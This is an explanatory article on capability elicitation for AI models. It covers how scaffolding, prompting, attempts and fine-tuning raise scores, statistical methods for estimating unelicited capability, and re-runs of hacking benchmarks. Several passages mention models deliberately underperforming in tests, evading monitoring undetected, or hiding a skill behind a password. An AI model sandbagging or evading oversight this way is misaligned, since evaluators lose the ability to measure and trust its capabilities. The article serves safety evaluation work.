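# Independent teams and competitions as checks on AI capability elicitation

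## What elicitation is and why one team's score is a lower bound

Capability elicitation means getting an artificial intelligence (AI) model to perform as well as it can on a task. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers do this to find out what a model can do, and in particular whether it can do something dangerous. A test score depends on the people running the test as well as on the model, so a second team with different methods may get a higher score from the same model on the same tasks. Independent teams and open competitions are therefore a check on any single result, because if they get a much higher score, the first one underestimated what the model can do.

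### Models, scaffolds and agents

A model here is usually a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the strengths of the connections in a neural network, which training adjusts on a huge number of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates pre-training, which gives a model broad knowledge, from post-training, which refines it for particular uses. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, is part of post-training.

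On its own, a model answers one prompt and stops. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model has no memory between calls. The model can write a request to run a command, but other software, called the scaffold, has to run it. The scaffold also gives the model its instructions, feeds the results back, trims the record when it grows too long and ends the run. An agent is a model and a scaffold working together in this loop. Many engineers call the scaffold a "harness". Hugging Face uses "harness" for the loop itself and "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions, but acknowledges that many people use "harness" for everything except the model.

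Testing an agent means testing the scaffold and the model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes in its definitions.

### What a team can vary

An elicitation team is a group that chooses its own methods to get the best result from a model on a given task. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, the UK government's testing body, lists the main techniques. Prompting takes the least effort. For example, a team can tell the model to plan first or to break a problem into parts. Tools come next, and a model that makes arithmetic mistakes without them may make none once it can run Python.

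A team's score can depend heavily on how many attempts it gives the model at each task. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 0.2 and five attempts, that is about 0.67. Testers report this as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Testers who use this measure assume that someone can recognise the correct attempt. On a hacking task this is easy, because the break-in either works or doesn't. On most other tasks the team needs a method of choosing among answers, such as a majority vote or a second copy of the model acting as critic, and a poor method loses much of the gain from extra attempts.

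Models can also waste their budget of tokens, the short chunks of text that they read and write. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, gives examples in its elicitation guidelines, including an agent that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of tokens left and one that checks every step so carefully that it runs out before finishing.

Unlike the other elicitation techniques, fine-tuning changes the model's weights. It can teach a model to use a tool properly or stop it from refusing a task on ethical grounds, but a team needs either the weights or the developer's cooperation. The AI Security Institute cites research that equates the combined effect of elicitation techniques with a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing power used for training.

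### One model, two scores

In an invented example, two teams test the same model on the same twenty computing tasks. The first team gives the model a command line, a short instruction and one attempt at each task. The model solves eight, so the team reports a score of 40%.

The second team starts by reading the records of the twelve failures. On two tasks the scaffold had cut off a long file before the line that the model needed. On two more the model gave up early, with most of its budget unspent. The other eight look like muddled reasoning. The team repairs the file reader and adds a sentence to the prompt saying how much budget remains, and the model now solves those four tasks. For the eight muddled ones, the team allows five attempts each and has the model write a check that its answer must pass. Two of them come right. The score is now fourteen out of twenty, or 70%, and the weights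 are exactly what they were before. (Real gaps can be wider: Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, cite a benchmark on which one model ranged from about 20% to 80% across scaffolds.)

Six tasks remain unsolved, and neither team knows whether the model could do them. The ceiling is the best score that any elicitation method could get from a given model within a stated budget. Headroom is the difference between the ceiling and the best score so far. If the ceiling in this example were 85%, headroom would have been 45 points after the first team's work and 15 after the second's. In practice, the teams cannot calculate headroom because they know only their own scores, not the ceiling.

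The phrase "within a stated budget" matters because the second team used up to five attempts where the first used one, and some of its gain would not count under a one-attempt rule. The budget must also specify what training is allowed. A team that fine-tuned the model on the answers to the twenty tasks would score 100% but learn nothing about the model. The usual protection, described in the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, is to develop methods on one set of tasks and measure the score on another.

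### The asymmetry between success and failure

A model that completes a task has the capability, but a failure may be the fault of either the model or the team testing it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, concluded that tests can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds, because no principled method exists for telling whether a team has elicited a model as well as possible. Better scaffolding, more fine-tuning or some new way of interacting with the model could always turn a failure into a success. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes the same point in terms of performance and competence, since failing at a task does not imply lacking the underlying ability. By late 2026, *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) treated the idea as widely accepted in the field.

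If *C* is the ceiling and *S* is the score a method reaches within the budget, then *S* ≤ *C*, ignoring random variation between runs. This holds for every team, so the best of ten teams' scores is also a lower bound, though a better one than a single team's.

Models can also fail because the test is broken or because they underperform on purpose. Anthropic advises that when a leading model scores 0% over many attempts at a task, the task is usually at fault. It mentions a benchmark audit that found some tasks required a script without specifying where to save it, though the grading software checked only one location. OpenAI pushed its model GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring and found that it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection. Deliberate failure is harder to fix with extra effort, because Mahran proved that no test of behaviour can expose a model that exactly imitates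 a weaker one. Most of the evidence from rival teams concerns the more ordinary case, in which better elicitation would improve the model's performance.

A success can also overstate what a model can do. The model may have memorised the solution, guessed luckily or relied on its scaffold. Riegler and colleagues built a bug-finding pipeline around a very small model, with hand-written pattern detection and a prepared collection of exploits, and it found all nine of the weaknesses they had planted. Without those hand-made parts, the same model found none that the researchers could confirm by crashing the program. The nine successes belonged to the whole system, so crediting them to the model alone would overestimate it. A high score also doesn't guarantee usefulness outside the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that results before release often seem to overstate what a system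 can do in practice, since tests leave out much of the complexity of real work. A success is therefore firm evidence about a particular system on a particular kind of task, and any broader conclusion needs further argument.

### When a low score serves as evidence of safety

Developers use low scores to argue that a model is safe, reasoning that if it did not show a dangerous capability in testing, it probably cannot use that capability to cause harm. Whether this argument holds depends on how far the score could rise with better elicitation. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 60% on the twenty tasks in the example. The first team's score is below that threshold, and the second team's is well above it. If the developer had hired only the first team, it could have released the model without the safeguards and still technically kept its promise.

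How close a team must get to the model's full capability depends on who else will try to elicit it. For deliberate misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart say evaluators must outperform the attackers. Evaluators can probably outperform amateurs, but may not outperform a state with specialists and money. If the weights leak or the developer publishes them, attackers start from nearly the same position as evaluators, though evaluators sometimes have other advantages, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. The standard is even higher for an AI system acting autonomously against its developer's wishes, because it might use abilities that no human tester had managed to elicit.

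A low score also becomes less reliable over time, because elicitation methods improve after the test. METR (2024), in a companion report on improvements made after training, suggests adding a safety margin to cover what the developer, or someone who has stolen the weights, might unlock later. Setting that margin means guessing how much higher the score could go.

The European Union's code of practice for AI now requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, minimise under-elicitation and match the abilities of likely misusers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Showing that a team has done this is harder than promising it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks on this point because its policy commits it to avoid underestimating its models and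 names suitable techniques, but offers no evidence that the effort would match an attacker's.

Academic papers often omit even basic settings. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited thousands of published evaluations and found that only about a fifth of full-text articles on reasoning models (which can work through a problem at length before answering) disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. When an article omits this, readers cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or the way it was tested.

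### Why a team misjudges its own thoroughness

METR's guidelines are a serious attempt to define when a team has done enough elicitation, but they leave much of the decision to the team's own judgement. The team works on a set of practice tasks and sorts the failures into three groups. Some are "spurious", such as a bug in the scaffold or a refusal, and the team must fix these or count the runs as successes. Others are "real", with no obvious fix. The rest are trade-offs, where a change that helps on one task would hurt on another. The team may stop once it has dealt with every spurious failure and has either addressed all the major types of failure or addressed the five biggest causes and found new ones still appearing. It then declares that it knows of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and that another team would probably not do much better. METR described the guidelines as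 informed guesswork and had not run a full evaluation under them when it published them.

The phrase "no obvious fix" is the weak point, because what looks obvious depends on what the team has seen before. In the invented example, the first team could have read the eight muddled transcripts, classed them as real failures in good faith and stopped, because it had never thought of having the model write its own checks. A team may well be right that it knows of no easy improvement, but one could still exist. Experience gives limited help. The AI Security Institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says that current methods transfer poorly between models and tasks, so a team that got the most out of last year's model may be using outdated methods.

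Teams also stop when progress slows. This is a sensible way to spend money, but a team can't tell from a run of failed ideas whether the model has reached its limit or the team has run out of good ideas. Deadlines shorten the search further. The AI Security Institute sorts its tests into tiers. The lightest takes a few days, and the institute has low confidence in it as a measure of the most advanced capabilities. The deepest takes several weeks. Although its methods include fine-tuning and custom scaffolds, the institute said it had a long way to go before it could claim to be near the ceiling that a well-motivated actor could reach.

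Finally, the team may prefer a low score. A developer that wants a high score on a programming test, to attract customers, has an interest in a low score on a test of weapons knowledge, where a high one brings delay and expense. Even without cheating, the team can end up with a low score by looking less hard for fixes. METR tries to limit this problem by letting researchers use their discretion over which runs to exclude or repeat, but never to lower the total. If the score drops noticeably after such changes, METR counts that as evidence of gaming. This rule can expose bad exclusions but not ideas the team never tried, which is presumably why METR says that, ideally, another team should attempt to beat the result.

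Such attempts take several forms:

- Later teams re-run a published test on the same model with their own methods, and any higher score shows a minimum for what the first team missed.
- A single evaluator runs several scaffolds side by side on one model, so that differences in score come from the scaffold or from chance.
- In contests, such as the hacking competitions known as capture-the-flag, many teams work on the same problems under common rules.
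- Prizes and bounties pay outsiders for getting high performance from an AI system on a set task.
- In tests with a known ceiling, experimenters take a model whose full ability they already know, for example one trained to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password, and see how much of that ability a team can recover.
- An outside tester, meaning an organisation other than the developer, measures the developer's model for itself, and readers can compare the two results.

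## What the spread of scores between teams can say about headroom

These checks all produce several scores for the same model, and the scores usually differ. The size of the differences is an unreliable measure of how much capability nobody has found yet. If seven teams finish within two points of each other, they may all be far below the model's limit. If they finish thirty points apart, the best team may already be close to it.

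### A simple model of a team's score

Suppose several teams test one model on the same tasks with the same budget. A team's score *S* then has four parts:

*S* = *C* − *B* − *d* + *e*

Here *C* is the ceiling. *B* is the shared shortfall, the part of the headroom that every team misses for the same reason. For example, nobody may have thought of a technique that will be routine next year, or the developer may bar outsiders from fine-tuning the model. The team's own shortfall, *d*, comes from mistakes only it made, such as the file reader that cut off long files in the invented example of the twenty tasks. Run-to-run noise, *e*, is the variation in score when the same model and scaffold are run again unchanged.

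Subtracting one team's score from another's gives

*S*₁ − *S*₂ = (*d*₂ − *d*₁) + (*e*₁ − *e*₂)

and both *C* and *B* have dropped out. The spread, which is how far the teams' scores lie apart, depends only on the teams' own shortfalls and on noise. Say three teams score 61, 62 and 63. The ceiling might be 65 with a shared shortfall of 1 point, which leaves the best team 2 points of headroom. Or it might be 95 with a shared shortfall of 31, which leaves 32 points. Each team would get exactly the same score either way, so no statistical treatment of the three numbers can tell these cases apart.

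The spread between teams' scores reflects only the differences between their individual shortfalls. If every team happened to lose at least five points to its own mistakes, subtracting one team's score from another's would cancel those five points too.

The model is crude because it leaves out that scores cannot go above 100%, that one technique may help only in combination with another, and that real teams rarely have equal budgets. But refining it would not justify inferring small headroom from close agreement between teams, because whatever all the teams have in common still cancels out when their scores are compared.

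Noise can make equally good teams score differently. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) reports that one unchanged system, run 21 times on a mathematics contest, solved anywhere from 34 to 42 of the 50 problems. If noise is independent of skill, the variances add, so subtracting the variance of repeated runs from the total variance leaves the variance due to the teams. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up existing programs, gives a standard deviation between independent runs of about 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 points for another model, Hy4-Preview, though these figures are rough because each comes from three runs. If the scores in a field of teams had a standard deviation of 5 points, the smaller noise figure would imply that real differences between teams had a standard deviation of √(25 − 6.2), or about 4.3 points. With the larger figure it would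 be about 2.3 points, and most of the variance would be noise.

Little variation between runs is not evidence of small headroom either. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted the same 50 desktop computing tasks five times. It fully solved 42 of them every time, two of them four times and the other six never. Allowing five attempts instead of one raised the share of tasks solved only from 87.2% to 88%. But five runs with the same setup cannot show whether the six remaining tasks are beyond the model, badly specified or unsolvable with that particular scaffold.

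Scores can also bunch together because the test is saturated, meaning that the best entrants solve nearly every task. If four teams all score 100%, there is no headroom left on that test, but their scores don't measure how the model would do on harder tasks. A tie slightly below the maximum is more ambiguous, because the last few tasks may be broken or may need something that no team tried. Someone has to examine those tasks to find out.

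### How much the best of several teams adds

The spread does help estimate how far a lone team is likely to fall below the best of a group. If scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best of 7 teams is on average about 1.35 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 14 is about 1.70 above it. With a standard deviation of 10 points, those gaps are 13.5 and 17 points, so doubling the field adds about 3.5 points. Earlier doublings add more, with a gain of 5.6 points from one team to two and another 4.7 from two to four.

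These numbers matter most when only one team ran the test. If that team is about average for such a field and scores 50%, the best of seven other teams from the field would probably score in the low sixties. A wide spread is therefore a good reason to distrust a single team's low score, though it doesn't show how much headroom the best team has left.

Some of the apparent gain is luck. If seven teams were equally good and differed only by noise with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the top score would still be about 6 points above the average. Rerunning the winning entry several times and reporting the mean removes most of this luck. Without reruns, the claim that the best score is a lower bound on the ceiling is weaker, particularly when many teams compete, because at least one is very likely to get a high score by chance.

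The figure of 3.5 points also depends on the shape of the bell curve's upper tail. If scores were instead spread evenly across a fixed band, with the same standard deviation of 10 points, doubling from 7 to 14 teams would add only 2 points and doubling again about 1, because the best teams would already be close to the top of the band. If scores followed an exponential distribution, in which most teams cluster at the bottom and a few get far ahead, the first doubling would add 6.6 points and the second slightly more. Fourteen scores are too few to tell reliably which of these shapes is right, yet the largest forecast is three times the smallest for the first doubling and about six times for the second.

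A study of language models gives a sense of how much this can matter in practice, although its maximum is over prompts instead of teams. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each of 100 to 1,000 prompts was to draw a harmful answer from a model. They then forecast the highest such probability among tens of thousands of further prompts. One method fitted a normal distribution to all the transformed probabilities. The other fitted only the ten highest, using a curve meant for extremes. The normal method's forecast was too low 72% of the time, against 34% for the method based on the top ten. For safety work an underestimate is the worse mistake, and here the convenient assumption produced it more than twice as often. (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the same branch of statistics to forecast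 risk on unseen queries.)

These formulas forecast what more teams from the same population would achieve, not the ceiling. As more teams enter, some team's own shortfall will probably get close to zero, and the best score will approach *C* − *B*, which is still below the ceiling by the shared shortfall. The normal formula can also predict impossible scores. With a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 10 points, it predicts that the best of a thousand teams will score 102%.

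### Estimating a limit from the top scores

Sports statisticians have worked on a similar problem for decades, since a world record is a lower bound on what an athlete could do. Their main tool is extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and minima. It sets aside ordinary results and fits a curve only to those above a high threshold *u*. The curve has a scale σ, which measures how spread out the top results are, and a shape ξ. If ξ is negative, there is an upper limit, or endpoint, at

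*u* + σ/(−ξ)

and if ξ is zero or positive, there is no limit at all.

The endpoint depends heavily on the shape, ξ. With a threshold of 70 points and a scale of 5, a shape of −0.5 puts the endpoint at 80, and a shape of −0.2 puts it at 95. Estimating the shape precisely takes a lot of data. For *k* results above the threshold, the standard error is roughly (1 + ξ)/√*k*. With 14 teams, all above the threshold, and a true shape of −0.2, that is about 0.21. The estimate could easily fall anywhere from −0.6, which would put the endpoint at 78, to +0.2, which would mean no endpoint.

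Estimates of the fastest possible time for the men's 100 metres have changed considerably as the data improved. When *Records in Athletics through Extreme-Value Theory* (Einmahl and Magnus, 2006) first applied the method, Tilburg University announced that a man could run the distance in 9.29 seconds. The paper used one personal best from each of 970 men, the fastest of which was 9.78. *Ultimate 100m world records through extreme-value theory* (Einmahl and Smeets, 2011) used personal bests up to the middle of 2008 and estimated 9.51 seconds. *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records* (Einmahl and He, 2025) used 25,244 times by 5,618 men and produced the latest estimate, 9.56. Usain Bolt's world record is 9.58. Estimated headroom therefore shrank from about half a second to 0.02 seconds, with more than half of the change due to the revised estimate and the rest to Bolt's faster time.

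There are decent reasons to trust the latest estimate more than the first. Einmahl and He used the top 5% of results, which gave them well over a thousand race times, and found a shape of about −0.20, clearly negative. The answer stayed fairly stable when they used anything from the top 3% to the top 7%. They also allowed for differences between athletes, each of whom could contribute up to five race times. Alongside the point estimate, which they say runners may well beat, they published a more cautious bound of 9.49 seconds.

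When the shape parameter is close to zero, specialists using the same theory can disagree about whether a limit exists. Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021), in *Is there a cap on longevity?*, reviewed the statistics of extreme old age and found that point estimates typically indicate no upper limit to human life, with 95% confidence intervals that begin at around 130 years. Milholland, Dong and Vijg (2018), in *The shortness of human life constitutes its limit*, defended earlier evidence for a limit. They also argued that it hardly matters whether survival far beyond 120 is impossible or just astronomically unlikely, since nobody will live that long either way. For elicitation, the probability of exceeding a given score is probably more useful than the limit, because a developer mostly needs to know how likely some team is to exceed that score over the next year or two. Estimating that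 probability is also less ambitious than locating the limit.

Estimates of the limits of sports records can also miss a shortfall that all competitors share. Einmahl and Magnus define their ultimate record as what is possible with today's knowledge and equipment, and Einmahl and He likewise estimate the limit "under the current conditions". *Influence of advanced footwear technology on sub-2 hour marathon* (2021), a study of top times from 2001 to 2019, found that a new type of running shoe had improved performances. It estimated a 10% increase in the chance of a new men's marathon record in 2021. Data from runners in the old shoes could not have shown that gain, however many runners there were. A new elicitation technique that every team adopted would raise scores across the field in the same way.

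Weightlifting is even closer to elicitation, because the lifters choose what to attempt. A lifter who succeeds at 185 kilograms and fails at 190 gets a result of 185, though 188 might have been possible. *How much can a human being lift?* (Leonelli, 2026) modelled 117,892 attempts by 5,040 athletes, treating each athlete's true maximum as a hidden quantity. The estimated limit is one to three per cent above the heaviest recent lifts for men weighing 110 kilograms, and twelve to sixteen per cent above them for women weighing 86 kilograms. But competition results contain little information about how far below their own limits the athletes as a group set their weights, because the results would look almost the same if everyone held back by a somewhat larger margin. Leonelli had to set the amount of luck in each lift using outside evidence on how reliably people reproduce their maximum strength.

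Most AI comparisons have too little data to estimate an endpoint by the standards of this literature. A dozen teams is about a hundredth of the number of observations Einmahl and He had in the tail alone. A public contest may attract thousands of entries, but entrants copy one another's code, so the number of independent results is much smaller. Any test scored out of 100 also has a finite endpoint, so finding one would not be informative in itself. An estimate might still be useful if there were enough independent entries, the shape were clearly negative and the answer held under different thresholds, but it would be an estimate of *C* − *B*. Finding *B* takes evidence from outside the comparison, as it did in weightlifting.

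### Which tasks each team solved

A total score doesn't show which tasks a team solved. Two teams using the same model that each solve 24 tasks out of 50 may have solved the same 24, or 48 between them. In the second case, the model has solved twice as many tasks as either team's score suggests.

Suppose team A solves 30 tasks and team B solves 24, including 18 that team A also solved. Together they have solved 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different tasks. This total is a better lower bound on what the model can do than either team's score, and it requires no statistics. But it combines two budgets, and a single team would need to know which method to use on each task to reproduce it.

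Ecologists have a method for estimating what both teams missed. To count the fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them, release them, and later see what share of a second catch carries a mark. In this analogy the tasks that A solved are the marked fish. B solved 18 of A's 30 tasks, or 60%. If B does equally well on the solvable tasks that A missed, then B's 24 tasks are 60% of everything solvable, which makes 40. The general formula for this capture-recapture estimate is

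*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the two teams' counts and *m* is the number of tasks that both solved. Here it gives 30 × 24 / 18 = 40, so about four solvable tasks remain unfound. Even if the assumptions hold exactly, the standard error with counts this small is about three tasks.

The estimate assumes that B does equally well on the tasks A solved and on the rest, an assumption that usually fails. Some tasks are easy and both teams solve them, which inflates the overlap. Because the estimate divides by the overlap, it comes out too low.

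The same counts can come from a much larger pool. Suppose there are 60 solvable tasks, and 15 are so easy that every team solves them. A solves a third of the other 45, and B independently solves a fifth of them, so A's total is 15 + 15 = 30 and B's is 15 + 9 = 24. On average they share 3 of the harder tasks, which makes the overlap 18. These counts match the first case, so the formula again gives 40, but 24 solvable tasks remain unfound instead of four. If 17 tasks were easy instead of 15, the same counts could come from a pool of more than a hundred solvable tasks.

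The formula gives roughly *N*/(1 + *c*), where *c* is positive when both teams tend to succeed on the same tasks. Specialist teams could make *c* negative. If A concentrates on cryptography and B on web security, their successes overlap less than chance would predict, and the estimate is too high. When two teams work on tasks of mixed difficulty, *c* is probably positive in most cases and the estimate too low, so it is best read as a rough minimum. Researchers can check the method where they know the true total, for instance by planting bugs in a program.

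More teams allow a better estimate, based on how many tasks only one or two of them solved. If ten teams compete and many tasks are solved by exactly one of them, there are probably others that every team narrowly missed. A common formula in ecology estimates the number of unseen species as the square of the number seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. If 8 tasks were solved by exactly one team and 4 by exactly two, the estimate is 64/8, or about 8 more solvable tasks that no team solved.

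Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied a refined version of this idea to what a single model knows. They asked each model tens of thousands of times to name mathematical theorems, checked the names against reference works, and counted how often each one came up. ChatGPT-4o named 702 theorems, and the method estimated a total of 1,189. Correcting for unseen knowledge also changed the ranking of the models. The estimate covers only what would emerge from a hundred times as many requests of the same kind, so it might miss theorems that only a different prompt would bring out.

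Here too, the estimate misses any shortfall the teams share, just as an estimate of a fish population misses fish too large for the net used in both catches. If a task needs a tool that neither team gave the model, neither team has any chance of solving it, and *N* does not include it.

### When every team fails

For the most dangerous capabilities, the question may be whether a model can do one particular thing at all. If every team reports failure, the spread of scores is no help. The useful quantity is then how much more likely those reports would be if the model lacked the capability than if it had it.

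Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for this kind of evidence. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a testing procedure produces a harmful result from an unsafe model, and *q*₀ the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. If *n* independent attempts all find nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by

[(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]^*n*

Kaur's paper is about rates of harmful output. This section applies the formula to whether a capability exists, treating one team's whole effort as one attempt. That adaptation and the numbers that follow are not Kaur's.

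If there are no false successes, *q*₀ is zero and a model without the capability always fails. If each of three independent teams also has a 60% chance of finding the capability when it exists, the probability that all three miss it is 0.4³ = 0.064. Three failures would then be strong evidence that the model lacks the capability. For someone who started at 50%, they would lower the odds that the model has it from even to 0.064 to 1, which is a probability of 6%.

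It depends heavily on their independence. Suppose there is a 30% chance that, if the capability exists, some blind spot hides it from all of them. They may all be using the same kind of scaffold, or the model may be deliberately hiding the ability. Keep each team's overall chance of success at 60%, which means that a team succeeds about 86% of the time when there is no blind spot. The chance that all three fail is now 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.143³, or about 0.302, and a 50% prior falls only to 23%. (If 60% is instead each team's chance when there is no blind spot, the result is 26%.)

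| Teams that tried and failed | Probability of the capability, independent teams | Probability of the capability, 30% chance of a common blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 14% | 24% |
| 3 | 6% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 23% |

In the blind-spot case, the first team's failure provides nearly all the evidence. Three failures provide about as much evidence as 1.3 independent ones, and the seven further teams in the last row add almost nothing. If three teams fail and the model does have the capability, the probability that a blind spot caused the failures is about 99%.

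Adding a different kind of team helps far more than adding another similar one. Suppose a fourth team has access to the weights, can fine-tune the model, and has a 60% chance of finding the capability, if it exists, whether or not the blind spot does. If this team fails too, the probability that the model has the capability drops from 23% to 11%. This is a reason to choose teams with different access and methods, even if that means having fewer of them.

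In *Too good to be true* (2016), Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues found the same effect in police line-ups. They calculated how sure a court should be of a suspect's guilt when every witness picks out the same person. If the court starts from even odds and there is as little as a 1% chance that the line-up is biased towards the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses can make it 95% sure. Beyond a certain point, further agreement lowers confidence, because real witnesses make mistakes and perfect agreement suggests a biased line-up. The effect is milder when teams all fail to elicit a capability, because a model that lacks the capability would also produce unanimous failure. Extra failures eventually stop lowering the probability that the model has the capability, but they never raise it.

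The 30% is invented, and nobody has a good way to measure the true figure for elicitation teams, but evidence from software engineering suggests it isn't zero. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers at two universities separately wrote a program to the same specification, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, varying the agent software, the model and the programming language. When 48 of the programs were run on a million test cases, two or more failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

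Many of the joint failures had one cause. The specification asked for the smallest circle that encloses three points, and programs from several agents computed the circle passing through all three, which is often larger. Other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification. Elicitation teams also start from the same task description, and often from the same published advice on prompting, so similar joint failures seem likely. Still, when Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the mean number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Correlated teams are therefore still worth having, as long as nobody multiplies their failure rates as though the teams were independent.

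Applying the formula to a real model requires a value for *q*₁. Kaur says that estimating it takes a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. Organisers could give each team such a model without telling them and count how many find the ability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build these reference models but almost never report the success rate on them, and without that rate a reader cannot judge how much a failure to find the capability means. The rate may also overstate how often teams would succeed on a real model, which might recognise a test and behave differently from the reference.

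Counting the attempts correctly matters just as much. In Kaur's terms, an expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial. By the same logic, two teams that share a scaffold or exchange notes during the work should count as less than two trials.

| Pattern | What it implies | What it does not imply |
|---|---|---|
| Wide spread, well beyond run-to-run noise | Method matters on this test. The weaker teams missed at least the distance to the best repeatable score, and a lone team's low score deserves little trust. | That the best team has a lot of headroom left. It may already be at the ceiling. |
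| Narrow spread | The teams' own shortfalls are similar, so another team of the same kind would probably add little. | That headroom is small. A large shared shortfall gives the same pattern. |
| Tie at the maximum | The test is saturated if the tie is at 100%. If the tie is lower, someone should examine the tasks that every team failed. | That the teams are equally good, or that the model could do no better on harder tasks. |
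| Low overlap between the tasks solved | The union is well above any one team's score, and more solvable tasks probably remain. | A reliable count of what remains. Specialist teams push the estimate up, common easy tasks push it down, and tasks beyond every team's methods never enter it. |

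## Later teams that re-ran an earlier team's test

The best-known re-runs of published tests covered two hacking tests in 2024 and a mathematics contest in 2025. In each, the later team at least doubled the original score. But the increases reflect a mix of better methods, extra attempts, changes to the test and sometimes a different model, so they don't show the effect of better methods alone.

### Two hacking tests from 2024

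In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests that includes finding and exploiting memory bugs in C++ programs. Models did badly, and Meta's researchers concluded that the models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the format made the tests unrealistically hard. Meta gave the model a whole source file and accepted only a single answer, the input that would break the program, so the model had no room to reason or try anything out.

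Glazunov and Brand's scaffold, Project Naptime, let the model reason at length, browse the code, run Python for exact calculations and watch the program in a debugger. Software then checked automatically whether the attack had worked. The model got up to 16 steps per attempt and up to 20 separate attempts. The top score rose from 5% to 100% on the buffer overflow tests, where the model must write past the end of a block of memory to make the program print an otherwise impossible result. On the "advanced memory corruption" tests, where it must crash the program, the top score rose from 24% to 76%. (These are average scores that include partial credit.)

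Glazunov and Brand also re-ran Meta's own prompt, so the causes can be separated for GPT-4 Turbo, the model behind both new records.

| Set-up for GPT-4 Turbo | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, shortcut removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | 2% | 16% | 12% |
| Meta's prompt with a crash detector, 1 attempt | not run | 32% | 26% |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts (with the crash detector on the memory corruption tests) | 20% | 42% | 32% |
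| Naptime, 1 attempt | 71% | 36% | 32% |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 100% | 76% | 55% |

On buffer overflow, most of the gain came from the Naptime scaffold, which raised the model's score from 2% to 71% on a single attempt. On memory corruption, the scaffold accounted for a smaller share of the gain. GPT-4 Turbo rose from 16% to 76% (the 24% was another model's score). Of those 60 points, 34 came from Naptime, 16 from adding a crash detector that makes memory errors show up reliably, and 10 from allowing 20 attempts. Some of the programs also had an unintended shortcut: one unexpected character in the input could crash them. With the shortcut removed, Naptime's advantage was 6 points on one attempt and 23 points on twenty. Extra attempts with Meta's prompt had stopped helping by the tenth, while Naptime's score was still rising.

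Naptime also had shortfalls. Its prompt, like Meta's, left out that the model needed to exploit a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, the score of the smaller model Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 26% to as much as 72% on buffer overflow. Doubling the number of steps raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 60% to 76% on memory corruption.

The other 2024 case concerns InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level hacking challenges. The original paper reported that GPT-4 solved 40 of them, and a Google DeepMind team later reported 24 out of 81 for Gemini 1.0. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) reported in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* that their agents solved 81 out of 85, or 95%. The team worked at Palisade Research, a non-profit that later invited AI teams to compete against humans in hacking contests.

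Most of Turtayev and colleagues' changes were mundane. The old scaffold showed the model only its last five actions and cut each result off at 500 characters. The new one showed the whole history and allowed 3,500 characters per result. They also installed the hacking tools that the model kept trying to use, made it write commands in a fixed format, and raised the limit from 10 turns to 30. The biggest improvement came from ReAct, a well-known prompting method in which the model writes down a thought before each action. They then added a planning step. No single change explains the result. When they undid the changes one at a time, the largest loss from any change to the scaffold was 8 tasks, from dropping the fixed format, and most losses were 2 to 4.

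Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, described this as going from 40% to 92% with GPT-4o in five weeks. The 92% is correct for GPT-4o, since the 95% agent used a stronger model, o1-preview, for planning, but the 40% was GPT-4's score. A fairer starting point is Palisade's own run of GPT-4o in an agent modelled on the original, which solved 26 of the 85 tasks with one attempt each and 43 with ten. The finished agent solved 79 with five attempts, so better scaffolding nearly doubled the ten-attempt score with half as many attempts.

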